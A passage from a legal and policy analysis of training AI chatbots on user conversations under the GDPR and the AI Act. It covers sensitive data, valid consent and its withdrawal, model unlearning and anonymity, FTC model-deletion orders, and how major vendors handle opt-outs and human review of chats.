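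The decision implies that one sensitive conversation does not bring the whole log under Article 9, since otherwise the company could not have relied on legitimate interest for the rest. The authority must therefore think that a company can separate conversations, at least well enough to apply different rules to them. The Cologne court cited the CJEU's rule on mixed data without drawing this distinction. The Belgian approach works only if the company can sort the conversations, but it is more practical for training and fits the aim of Article 9 better, since the programmer in conversation A gains nothing from the ban on using someone else's diagnosis.

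### Would this make all free text sensitive?

Many companies that do not train AI have the same problem. Job applicants mention a disability in a cover letter, and customers describe their health when they complain about a late delivery. De lege data calls every free-text field a potential gateway for sensitive data and notes that no company can fully prevent people from entering such data. Pfitzer expects the Cologne reasoning to reach customer service bots, shopping advisers and appointment assistants, and thinks a notice asking people not to share such details would make no difference.

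Taken literally, the rule on indirect data covers even ordinary questions. If a partner's name reveals sexual orientation, so does "What should I buy my husband for his birthday?", as long as the company knows who is asking and whether they are a man or a woman. The company would then need explicit consent to learn from a question about gifts. Few people would feel protected by this, and a rule that covers almost every conversation would encourage companies to ask everyone for consent to everything.

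This is a good reason to read "reveal" narrowly, but it does little to justify letting companies train on whatever people type. An online shop cannot stop a customer from mentioning an illness, and it has to read the message to reply, so it can reasonably be excused for receiving the data. Training is an additional use that the company chooses. The excuse is much weaker there, because the company can leave out any conversation it has doubts about and still answer the user. Article 9 does not distinguish between receiving data and training on them, but a court could reach a similar result by asking, as the CJEU did for search engines, what the company was able to do.

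The objection is also weaker in clear cases. Any reading of Article 9 that leaves it a purpose would cover a diagnosis, an account of someone's sex life or a prayer. Many of the most emotional conversations contain something like this, so even a narrow reading would cover much of what makes emotional reactions valuable for training.

### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates only some methods of detecting emotions. It defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice.

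The words people type are not biometric data, so neither the Claude Code function that searches prompts for profanity nor a language model that labels a typed message as distressed is an emotion recognition system. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's banned practices confirm that analysing the content of written text falls outside the definition, but they treat the way someone types, such as their keystroke rhythm, as biometric.

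Software that processes voice or video can count as an emotion recognition system, depending on its purpose. A program that only turns speech into text does not, even if the speaker is crying. The Act's preamble also excludes detecting obvious expressions, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. Labeling a speaker "distressed" would therefore meet the definition, but labeling them "sobbing" might not. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, by contrast, the company's purpose is irrelevant.

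The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and whoever uses such a system has to tell the people exposed to it. If the programmer in conversation A is at work, the developer can log a typed insult without breaching the ban, but using a voice assistant to infer the same frustration from the programmer's tone might breach it.

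Whether a feeling counts as sensitive data depends more on the technology used than on the degree of intrusion. The typed message in conversation B reveals much more about someone's state of mind than a tremor in the voice would. The GDPR gives that message special protection because of the diagnosis. It might not give the same protection to a recording of someone crying, because Article 9 covers biometric data only when they are used to identify a person, and crying alone does not reveal an illness. A typed feeling that reveals nothing about health, belief or sexuality falls outside both rules, so only the GDPR's ordinary requirements apply to it.

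### Must a filter read what it removes?

A company that follows the Belgian decision without asking every user for consent has to find the sensitive conversations and remove them. A company that promises not to train on special categories of data also has to find and remove them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has obtained that promise from several technology companies and is still in talks with them.

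The GDPR's definition of processing includes consulting, storing and erasing data, so a filter that scans conversations for signs of illness processes health data even though its purpose is to remove it. On a literal reading of Article 9, the company would need explicit consent from the people whose conversations it wants to leave out of training.

Regulators do not seem to accept that result. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB recommends filters both before and after collection. *Art. 9 DSGVO und KI-Chatbots*, by the law firm Löffel Abrar, likewise treats technical and organisational measures as a way to limit the processing of sensitive data that users impose on a company. The Council's proposed exception for sensitive data left in a training set by accident would require companies to delete any they find, which assumes that they are allowed to look for it. None of these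 sources identifies an exception in Article 9(2) that covers filtering, but it would be perverse to read a rule that protects sensitive data as a ban on removing it.

The argument for allowing a filter holds only if the filter is used for nothing else. It should run before conversations enter the training copy, and the company should delete its results afterwards. A company that stored "excluded: depression" next to a user's account would have created a new health record, and one that used the result to choose advertisements would repeat Snap's mistake.

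Filters also make mistakes. Suppose that 50,000 of a million conversations are sensitive and a filter catches 98% of them. The other 1,000 would still reach the training set. If the filter also wrongly removed 3% of the ordinary conversations, the company would lose 28,500 that it could have used. These figures are invented, but any real filter makes both kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other. Under the strict reading of the CJEU's rule on mixed data, a single missed conversation would bring the remaining set under the ban. The Belgian approach seems to allow for reasonable effort, although the authority's announcement does not mention a tolerable error rate.

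The EDPB suggests syntax-based filters, which look for patterns of characters. These work well for account numbers but not for illness, because people describe illness in many different ways. A language model would do better, but it would have to interpret everyone's private conversations. Someone would also have to train and test it on examples of sensitive chats, though using invented examples would avoid part of that problem. Neither kind of filter can resolve borderline cases, because lawyers disagree about them.

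A company can avoid much of the sorting. The EDPB recommends that developers who scrape the web leave out sites that by their nature contain certain types of data. By analogy, a chatbot company could leave out entire products, such as a companion character or a health assistant, and train only on its coding tool. It would not have to judge individual conversations, although some conversations with the coding tool would still mention illnesses. The company could also train only on conversations whose users had given valid, explicit consent in advance. It would then need to filter only what those users said about other people.

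### The three conversations under Article 9

Neither the swearing nor "perfect, thanks" in conversation A reveals anything in a special category. But if the programmer was working on software for a clinic and pasted in real patient records with the error message, the log contains health data about people who don't know the conversation took place. A remark such as "I've had a migraine all day and now this" would also be health data. In both cases the developer can remove the sensitive part and still use the rest to train the model on coding, so Article 9 should rarely prevent training on conversations like this one.

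Conversation B is sensitive from its first message. The company could not train on it without explicit consent, even if it had announced the training. Deleting the word "depression" would not be enough, because a reader could still guess the illness from the doctor, the difficult working week and the person's need for comfort. The company could avoid training on the message by keeping only an anonymous count of complaints about brisk advice, but it would still have to read the message to count it, which raises the same puzzle as the filter.

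Whether Article 9 applies to conversation C depends on what the friend wrote. Trouble in a marriage is private, but it isn't a special category of data. If her messages mention an affair, a miscarriage or her husband's drinking, they contain sensitive data about her, him or both. Under the Lithuanian ruling, even her husband's name would arguably be sensitive. The user cannot give explicit consent on the friend's behalf, so the developer would have to remove her messages or leave out the conversation.

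A user's crying probably does not reveal an illness, so leaving it out of a transcript removes nothing that Article 9 of the GDPR protects. If the developer runs software on a recording of the crying to infer distress, that software is likely to count as emotion recognition under the AI Act, and the developer would have to tell the user. If the user explains the tears by saying that their marriage ended after they had a mental breakdown, that statement would be health data whether spoken or typed.

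## Valid consent, and what happens when it is withdrawn

To train on conversation B, a company needs the person's explicit consent, because the conversation contains a diagnosis. For ordinary conversations, it can rely on consent instead of legitimate interest. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented, and the person can withdraw consent at any time.

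### The conditions

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), people consent freely if they have a real choice and lose nothing by refusing or changing their minds. In one example, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it does not need in order to work. A user agrees, later withdraws her consent, and finds that the app now works only partly. The EDPB concludes that her consent was never valid, so the company must delete all the data it collected about her movements.

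Consent is specific if it covers a stated purpose, and a company with several purposes has to ask about each one. A cable television network with consent to recommend films based on people's viewing habits needs new consent before it lets other companies use those habits to target advertisements. A purpose like "improving user experience" is too vague for consent, according to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026).

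To give informed consent, people need to know at least who the company is, which kinds of data it wants to use and for what, and that they can withdraw. They don't need to know how training adjusts a parameter to understand that a company will use their words to shape its replies to strangers. The German law firm BRANDI therefore seems too pessimistic when it says in its newsletter *Information on data protection* (2025) that informed consent is hardly feasible for AI training because the processing is so complex.

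Unambiguous consent requires a deliberate act. The EDPB's example closest to AI training is a program that asks to send non-anonymous crash reports to help improve the software. The user consents by ticking an optional box marked "I consent". A coding assistant could ask to use conversation A in much the same way.

For explicit consent, the person must also expressly state that they agree. The EDPB accepts a screen with Yes and No boxes if the text reads "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data". It rejects "It is clear to me that my data will be processed", which only acknowledges the processing. For medical records, it suggests a second step, such as asking the person to enter a code sent by text message.

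Consent does not permit a company to collect data it doesn't need. Even if the user in conversation C agreed, the company would need a reason to keep the recording of them crying.

### Terms, ticked boxes and thumbs

A company cannot obtain consent to training through the same click someone uses to accept its terms of service. A sentence in the terms may inform people about the training, but accepting the terms does not show that they agree to it.

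The leading case on default settings began with an online lottery that the German company Planet49 ran in 2013. The entry form had two checkboxes. Entrants had to tick one, which allowed sponsors to contact them, to take part. The other was already ticked and allowed Planet49 to place cookies, small files that tracked what entrants did on advertisers' websites. A Frankfurt appeal court accepted the pre-ticked box because entrants would realise they could untick it.

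The CJEU held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent. Someone who leaves the tick in place may not have read the text or even noticed the box, so nobody can tell whether they agreed. By the same reasoning, leaving a training setting on when it is on by default is not consent, though the setting may work as an opt-out when a company relies on legitimate interest.

Planet49 also argued that entrants had agreed to the cookies by pressing the button to take part. The CJEU replied that consent to one use of data "cannot be inferred" from wishes a person expressed for other purposes. This rules out treating a thumbs-up as consent to training, because the press, though deliberate, expresses an opinion about a reply. A company could follow the thumbs-up with a separate question about training, as long as it accepts the rating whatever the answer. It should not ask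 too often, because the EDPB warns that people stop reading consent requests when they see too many.

### Asking someone in distress

Suppose the assistant in conversation B asks for consent just after the person says its reply comforted them. The EDPB's guidelines contain no specific rule for people in distress, but they treat consent as invalid if inappropriate pressure or influence prevents someone from exercising their free will. They also state that power imbalances are not limited to employers and public authorities.

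Distress alone should not make consent invalid, since adults make more serious decisions than this while upset. The pressure comes from being asked at that moment, when the person may feel that they owe the assistant something or fear that it will become less helpful if they refuse. A request in the assistant's sympathetic tone would be especially hard to turn down.

Asking before the conversation avoids this pressure, but the person does not yet know what they will reveal. It would be better to ask a few days later, outside the chat, and keep the conversation out of training until the person agrees. By then they know what the conversation contains and have had time to calm down. The company should apply this delay to everyone, because picking out the distressed users would create new data about their health. The notification should not mention the subject of the conversation, in case someone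 else sees the screen.

### Children

Under Article 8, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by national law, which cannot be below 13. For younger children, a parent must give or authorise consent. The company must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent has done so, and the EDPB expects more checking when the risk is higher. An email to the parent may be enough for a low-risk use, while for a riskier one the company could ask the parent to make a one-cent bank transfer. Training on conversations about illness or family trouble is probably a riskier use.

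Parental consent is awkward for a chatbot because a teenager may be writing about the parent. According to the GDPR's preamble, counselling services offered directly to children do not need a parent's consent, so a child can seek help privately. This exemption probably does not also allow a company to train on what the child said, since the child can receive the help without the training.

Once children are old enough to consent to data processing themselves, they can withdraw the consent their parents gave, and the company has to tell them so. If they do nothing, their parents' consent remains valid. By then the company may have trained several models on their conversations, which is a good reason to leave children's conversations out of training data.

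### The friend who was never asked

The friend in conversation C has to decide for herself whether a company may train on her messages. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to information about anyone, whether or not they use the service.

If a user reads a friend's messages aloud to a chatbot, the company would not get the friend's valid consent by asking the user to tick a box confirming that everyone mentioned in the chat agrees. The company has to prove that the friend herself knew about the training and agreed to it. It could ask the user to forward her a request, but that would reveal that the user had shared her messages with a chatbot.

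BRANDI describes a similar weakness in the right to object on social networks, where an objection covers only what people publish from their own accounts. To keep information about themselves out of training, they would also need everyone around them to object in time.

### Services that refuse people who decline

Article 7(4) makes it very difficult for a company to offer its assistant only to people who agree to training, if the training is not necessary for the service. The EDPB's example is a photo-editing app that people cannot use unless they consent to location tracking and targeted advertising. Their consent is invalid because the app can edit photos without either. An assistant can likewise answer a question without training on it later. A company also cannot defend its terms by arguing that people could use a competitor's product.

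Charging people who refuse is less clearly unlawful. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the whole service. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether people had a real choice. The EDPB (2024) warned in its opinion on "consent or pay" models that the fee must not be so high that it prevents a free choice. It also considers harm likely when large platforms use this model, because people who neither consent nor pay may lose access to a service they depend on.

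A free assistant that trains on conversations and a paid one that doesn't might satisfy this wording, but the company would have to show why the fee is necessary. That is harder for an AI company than for a service funded by targeted advertising, which loses income whenever someone refuses it. The AI company loses only one person's conversations out of millions. Small rewards for agreeing are safer. The EDPB allows a shop to offer personalised discounts to customers who share their preferences, as long as those who withdraw consent still receive the general discounts.

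### A consent request for conversation B

A few days after the conversation, the company could show the person this request in the app:

> Example AI Ltd would like to train the language model behind its assistant on your conversation of 3 March. The aim is to give kinder and more useful replies to people who are ill or upset.
>
> We would use your messages and the assistant's replies, including what you wrote about your health. We would remove your name and account details, but someone who knows you might still recognise you. Our staff may read the text.
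>
> The assistant will work in the same way whether you say yes or no.
>
> You can withdraw on this page at any time. We would then delete the training copy and leave it out of future training. We might not be able to remove what a model had already learned from it.
>
> ☐ Yes, I consent to Example AI Ltd training its language model on this conversation, including the information about my health.
>
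> ☐ No

A vague request might instead read "Help us make your experience even better! By continuing, you agree that we and our partners may use your chats to improve our services", above a single button marked "Got it". The request names neither the company nor its partners, gives no specific purpose, and does not mention that the chats include a diagnosis or that employees may read them. The person cannot refuse, is not told that they can withdraw consent, and is treated as agreeing by continuing to use the product.

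The EDPB's minimum list does not include a warning that withdrawal may be incomplete, but the EDPB says that some situations call for more information. This is one of them, because people who expect withdrawal to undo everything may agree to something they would otherwise refuse. The company could test whether a panel of users understands the wording, as the EDPB suggests.

### Following a withdrawal through the system

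Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In another of the EDPB's examples, customers agree to marketing with one click when they buy festival tickets, but have to phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw. That breaches the GDPR even though the call is free. A company that obtains consent in its app has to let people withdraw there too, without making the service worse for them.

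If the person in conversation B agrees in March and withdraws consent in June, the company has to stop training on the conversation and delete the training copy, unless another purpose with its own legal basis justifies keeping it. The company should also delete what it derived from the conversation, such as reviewers' notes or a preference pair made from the brisk list and a gentler rewrite. It can find these only if it can still link them to the person. Removing every identifier makes the data safer but may leave the company unable to carry out a withdrawal, so it should keep the link in a separate, protected file.

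The conversation can remain in the person's chat history, which serves a different purpose. Strictly speaking, the company needs separate explicit consent to store the diagnosis there, because Article 9 has no exception for performing a contract. Withdrawing consent to training does not withdraw the consent to storage.

The company must also keep the conversation out of every later dataset, including any it has already begun to prepare. It cannot switch its legal basis to legitimate interest and keep using the conversation. The EDPB calls it "fundamentally unfair" to tell people that a company relies on their consent when it relies on another legal basis.

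Deleting the text does not change the models that have already learned from it. Training that took place before June remains lawful, because withdrawal applies only to the future. But whenever the company uses the reward model to score replies for a new assistant, what the reward model learned from conversation B may still have a tiny effect on which replies become more likely.

The reward model is also easier to replace. A company could regularly rebuild one as small as Meta's from the records it may still use. Retraining the whole assistant would cost far more. Since the conversation was used only in post-training, the company could return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat that stage, but this is still a lot of work for one person's withdrawal. Applying withdrawals together when the company trains the next version would be more practical.

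### Can a model unlearn a conversation?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the data. Other methods adjust the finished model to behave as if it had not been trained on that data, which takes less computation but is harder to verify. BRANDI wrote in September 2025 that deletion was not feasible with the technology then available. The EDPB refers cautiously to techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data".

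Suppressing personal data in a model's output is easier than removing it from the model. A filter can stop an assistant from displaying someone's telephone number, but the number may still be recoverable from the model's parameters. The EDPB notes that such measures may make it harder to obtain personal data by asking the model questions, but may not protect against someone with direct access to the model.

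The influence of conversation B is even harder to isolate. A developer can test whether a model retains a telephone number by trying to make the model produce it. But the influence of conversation B may be only a slight tendency toward gentler replies, which thousands of other conversations also encouraged, so no single output would show whether it was gone.

The person cannot easily check either. One possible test is membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. But the EDPB cites a 2024 paper by Zhang, Das and colleagues titled *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. People therefore have to rely largely on the company's records, or on an authority that can inspect them.

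### When is a trained model anonymous?

After a person withdraws consent, the company may want to keep using the models it has already trained. The GDPR does not apply to that use if the model is anonymous, because using it does not involve the person's data. According to EDPB Opinion 28/2024, a model that contains parameters instead of sentences is not necessarily anonymous, because training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the parameters, and someone may be able to extract that data.

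The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment has to cover all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. A model that has memorised one person's story can fail this test even if it reveals nothing about millions of others.

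The company has to support its claim with evidence. It can show that it removed personal data before training, or used differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. It should also test the model against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat training text. Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists those particular attacks. If the company's documents do not convince the authority, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

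A reward model that only a few employees can use, and that outputs a score instead of text, also offers fewer opportunities to extract personal data than a public assistant. The EDPB accepts that authorities may require less testing for an internal model. But some models can never be anonymous, such as one that a developer trains on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. If the company in conversation C used the recording that way, deleting the audio file would not remove the user's personal data from the model.

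### Training that was unlawful from the start

Withdrawal leaves earlier training lawful only if the consent was valid. If the company used the vague request, it never had valid consent, so its training on conversation B was unlawful from the start. Authorities can then impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to delete the unlawful part of the dataset. If deleting only that part is not possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. They may consider the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, the risks to people, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

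Deleting a large model because of one invalid consent would almost certainly be disproportionate. The argument for deletion is much stronger if a vague consent request misled millions of people.

If no authority orders deletion, whether the model can lawfully be used later depends mainly on whether it still contains personal data. If it does, and the company relies on legitimate interest to run it, the unlawful training counts against the company in the balancing test. Another company that adopts the model has to check how the developer obtained the data and cannot ignore a court or authority's ruling that the training was unlawful.

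The EDPB says that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the developer can prove that the model is anonymous. This follows from the GDPR's definition of personal data, but it creates a poor incentive. A company could train on diagnoses without consent, make sure that nobody can extract them, and keep the improved assistant. Authorities can still punish the company for the original training, but unless they order it to delete or retrain the model, it keeps the benefit.

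### Model deletion in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and children's privacy law, has obtained orders requiring companies to delete models. One case involved Everalbum, which developed the photo app Ever. In January 2021, the FTC alleged that the company had promised not to use facial recognition unless users chose it, but had switched it on automatically for most of them. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' uploads.

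Rohit Chopra, one of the commissioners, called the deletion of models an "important course correction", according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. He contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept algorithms derived from the data.

The next order concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed to children as young as eight. The FTC (2022) alleged that WW and Kurbo had collected information about children's food, activity and weight without properly notifying parents and obtaining their consent. Hundreds of users who had signed up as over 13 kept their access after changing their birth dates to show that they were younger. The companies had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data unless parents later agreed to its storage, and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

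That order may have had little effect on any model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained algorithms on the children's data. The law firm thought model deletion might become a standard penalty in FTC settlements, even in cases that were not really about algorithms.

The case against Amazon is closer to chatbot training because it involved recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon had repeatedly assured users that they could delete their recordings, but the FTC alleged that it kept children's recordings indefinitely and ignored parents' deletion requests. The settlement required Amazon to pay a $25 million penalty and delete inactive child accounts. According to the FTC, the settlement also barred Amazon from using voice, location and children's data to create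 or improve any product after customers had asked it to delete that data.

These terms restrict what Amazon may do with the data, whereas Everalbum also had to delete models it had already built. For the person in conversation B, a ban like Amazon's would have much the same effect as withdrawing valid consent under the GDPR. The company could not train its next assistant on the conversation, but it could normally keep the current one.

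## Opt-out in practice: product settings and the laws outside the EU

Most people who don't want a company to train on their chats have to find a setting and turn it off. The table compares the rules for personal accounts at five companies. The entries for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot come mainly from the companies' help pages, such as OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The entries for Meta AI and the default for Gemini come from a Stanford study, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

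| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal chats | On by default | On unless the user switches it off | On by default | On by default, with exceptions for some users and countries | On by default |
| Where the switch is | Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Privacy settings | Gemini Apps Activity, "Keep Activity" | Privacy, "Training on conversation activity" | No clear route in the policies |
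| Chats that switching off protects | New ones | Old and new ones, except in training already under way | Future ones | Future ones; a second page adds past ones | Not stated |
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off, 3 years if a person has reviewed them | 18 months | As long as Meta needs them |
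| Business accounts | Not used by default | Not covered by these terms | Separate terms may apply | Not used | Not stated |
| Does a rating send the chat after an opt-out? | Yes, the whole conversation | Yes, the whole conversation | Yes, with the last 24 hours of chats | Not stated | Not stated |

### What an opt-out covers

An opt-out may not cover conversations that have already taken place. If the person in conversation B opted out the next morning, Anthropic would leave the conversation out of future training, but it would stay in training runs already in progress and in finished models, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI promises only not to train on new conversations. Microsoft's page on privacy controls also mentions only future conversations, but Microsoft promises in its privacy FAQ to exclude past ones too, within 30 days. A Copilot user can't tell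 from the two pages which rule applies.

Deleting the conversation may not help either. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. A de-identified copy of conversation B could still contain the diagnosis and the difficult working week.

Some products have several switches. ChatGPT's main training setting doesn't cover extra context from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and voice mode has its own control. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, even if the user has switched training off, and says this is to protect against cyber misuse. Copilot has separate switches for text and voice. Google doesn't use audio or recordings from Gemini Live, its live conversation mode, to improve its services unless the user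 agrees. That is the best default for the user who cries in conversation C, but Google doesn't make the same promise about the transcript in its notice.

Users who opt out can also lose features. ChatGPT users keep their chat history when they switch training off, but Gemini has no setting that allows this. When Gemini users turn off Keep Activity, Google keeps their future chats for only 72 hours and doesn't save them to their history, and some connected apps stop working. Google relies on legitimate interest for training in the EU and the UK, so CNIL's recommendation that an objection must not affect a person's use of the service applies directly. Google's design is hard to reconcile with that recommendation.

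Microsoft's opt-out stops the company from training generative models on users' conversations, but the company can still use the conversations for "other general product or system improvements", advertising or safety. Copilot users can turn off personalised advertising separately. The exception for general improvements makes it hard to know what someone has refused, because it might cover measuring which replies make people angry.

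ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also offer temporary or incognito chats, which the companies don't use for training. These may suit conversation B best, but the person has to choose one before typing and gives up a record they might want to reread. If they save a temporary ChatGPT conversation, their usual training setting applies to it.

### Ratings after an opt-out

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, submitting a rating can send the conversation to the company for training even if the user has opted out. Anthropic doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Google collects the feedback along with the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Someone who rates a recipe in the evening may also send Google what they wrote about an illness that morning. Trained staff review the material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

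Developers need some context to interpret a rating, but the user has already refused training, and under *Planet49* a thumbs-up isn't consent to training. If the company relies on legitimate interest instead, and passes the balancing test only because its opt-out is unconditional, this exception undermines its case. In conversation C, the user's tap could release the friend's messages for training after the user had deliberately protected them.

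A company could also use ratings without the conversations around them. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives the example of models that learn from an aggregated set of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Totals can show that users dislike a certain style of reply, but not what was wrong with the brisk list in conversation B.

### The Stanford study

King and colleagues examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to check what users are shown. They coded the documents by hand, using categories based mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and a second team member checked each coding.

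The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its written policies didn't mention training, so they relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their comparison table therefore lists Amazon's default as "not specified".

Four of the six also appear to train on children's chats. Google does so for users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI do so because these companies accept teenagers and state no exception for them, although the researchers' table lists Amazon as not accepting teenagers. The lack of a stated exception is weak evidence of what the companies do, though it is a reason for them to explain their practices. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from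 training. Anthropic doesn't accept minors, but at the time of the study it didn't check ages when people opened accounts.

OpenAI now lets parents manage the training setting on a teenager's linked account. A proposed class action in California alleges that the company took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. The parental control would address only part of that complaint, because it works only if a parent has linked the account.

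The study's strongest finding is that, in nearly every case, important details were missing from the main privacy policy and appeared only in secondary policies or help pages. The team had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. This matters for purpose limitation because people can hardly expect a use they would have to piece together from that many documents.

King and colleagues also found that companies treat consumers and businesses differently. Conversations from organisations that pay for ChatGPT aren't used for training unless the organisation opts in, while individuals' conversations are used unless they opt out. If the programmer in conversation A shared the same code with the same assistant at work and at home, it might therefore be used for training only at home. The companies evidently can run a good service without training on every customer's conversations. They could ask consumers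 first, even if, as they may argue, business customers negotiate for this protection and consumer chats are more varied.

### Anthropic's change of terms

Until 2025 Anthropic's policy, unlike those of the other five, allowed training on chats only if the user had explicitly opted in, with limited exceptions such as safety review. On 28 August 2025 it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025). Existing users had until 8 October, postponed from 28 September, to choose a training setting if they wanted to keep using Claude. Anthropic also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training.

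Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, and they could refuse and keep using Claude. But the pop-up favoured acceptance, with a large blue Accept button that opted people in and a smaller toggle that let them opt out (Tom's Guide, *Claude AI will start training on your data soon*). Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. That description is better because someone who pressed Accept without touching the toggle did the same thing as the entrants in *Planet49* who left the tick in place.

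Anthropic handled old conversations more carefully. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, not to the whole archive. But Anthropic's training data can include the entire related conversation, so someone who returned to a year-old chat with a quick question may have made the older messages available too. A notice inside the old chat would have warned them.

According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company has revised the policy several times, most recently in July 2026, and users can still control whether Anthropic trains on their conversations.

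### How far defaults decide

None of these companies' help pages gives the share of users who have switched training off, so the best measurements come from other contexts. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about further surveys. The share who took part was 48% when people had to tick a box to be notified and 96% when they had to tick a box to avoid being notified.

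On these figures, half of the people enrolled under the opt-out would not have enrolled under the opt-in. They didn't necessarily object, since some will have had no opinion, and some of those who stayed out under the opt-in may have ignored the box. A survey invitation is much less private than a conversation about depression, so people might make more effort to refuse training. But the box in the experiment was on the page in front of them, whereas a chatbot user has to know that a setting exists and look for it.

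Other studies have also found that defaults affect people's choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 of them in a 2019 meta-analysis and found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though its size varied widely between studies. Defaults probably affect chatbot users' choices too.

A high participation rate under an opt-out is therefore poor evidence that users approve of training. It would be better to show users two equally prominent buttons, with neither selected, and require an answer. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up already required existing users to decide, so the company could have shown a neutral version to a random group and published the results. We would have learned more about what Claude's users wanted from those results than from any survey about health surveys.

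### The people who read the chats

People may still read a user's conversations after the user opts out of training. OpenAI allows authorised staff and service providers to read chats to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters and improve its models. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons. Google still uses human reviewers for safety when Keep Activity is off, and Microsoft offers no opt-out from human review.

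The contractors Cox described in September 2026 work on a programme known internally as Project Lily. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI to show where it tells users about this. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page.

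OpenAI discloses on its consumer data help page that service providers can access chats to improve models, and it asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. The page doesn't indicate the scale of this review, and most people don't visit a help page before they confide in an assistant. Google puts a similar warning in its main Gemini notice and includes a line about human review in Gemini itself. Anthropic told 404 Media that its reviewers see chats only from users who have the training setting on.

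According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations are. They say outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI will presumably cite the help page and the opt-out in its defence.

Four contractors told Business Insider that unredacted personal data was more common in their work for Meta than in similar projects for other companies, as Smith (2025) reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. They described seeing names, phone numbers, email addresses and explicit photos. King and colleagues add that reporters identified at least one person from chat data they had seen. Four workers' accounts can't establish how often this happens across the company,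 but Meta didn't deny it. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, and that those working on personalisation may access certain personal information under its published policies.

Human reviewers are useful because a person could notice that the brisk list in conversation B was unkind, where an automatic score might miss it. The companies usually advise users to leave out anything private, and Microsoft specifically mentions health. A person who followed that advice could not have had conversation B. The Cologne court gave such advice little weight when Snap relied on it, and it deserves little weight here too, since the companies promote their assistants for the kind of question that calls for private details.

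### The United States: promises and sensitive data

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company's legal position depends largely on what it has told its users. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In a February 2024 post, *AI (and other) Companies*, its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy.

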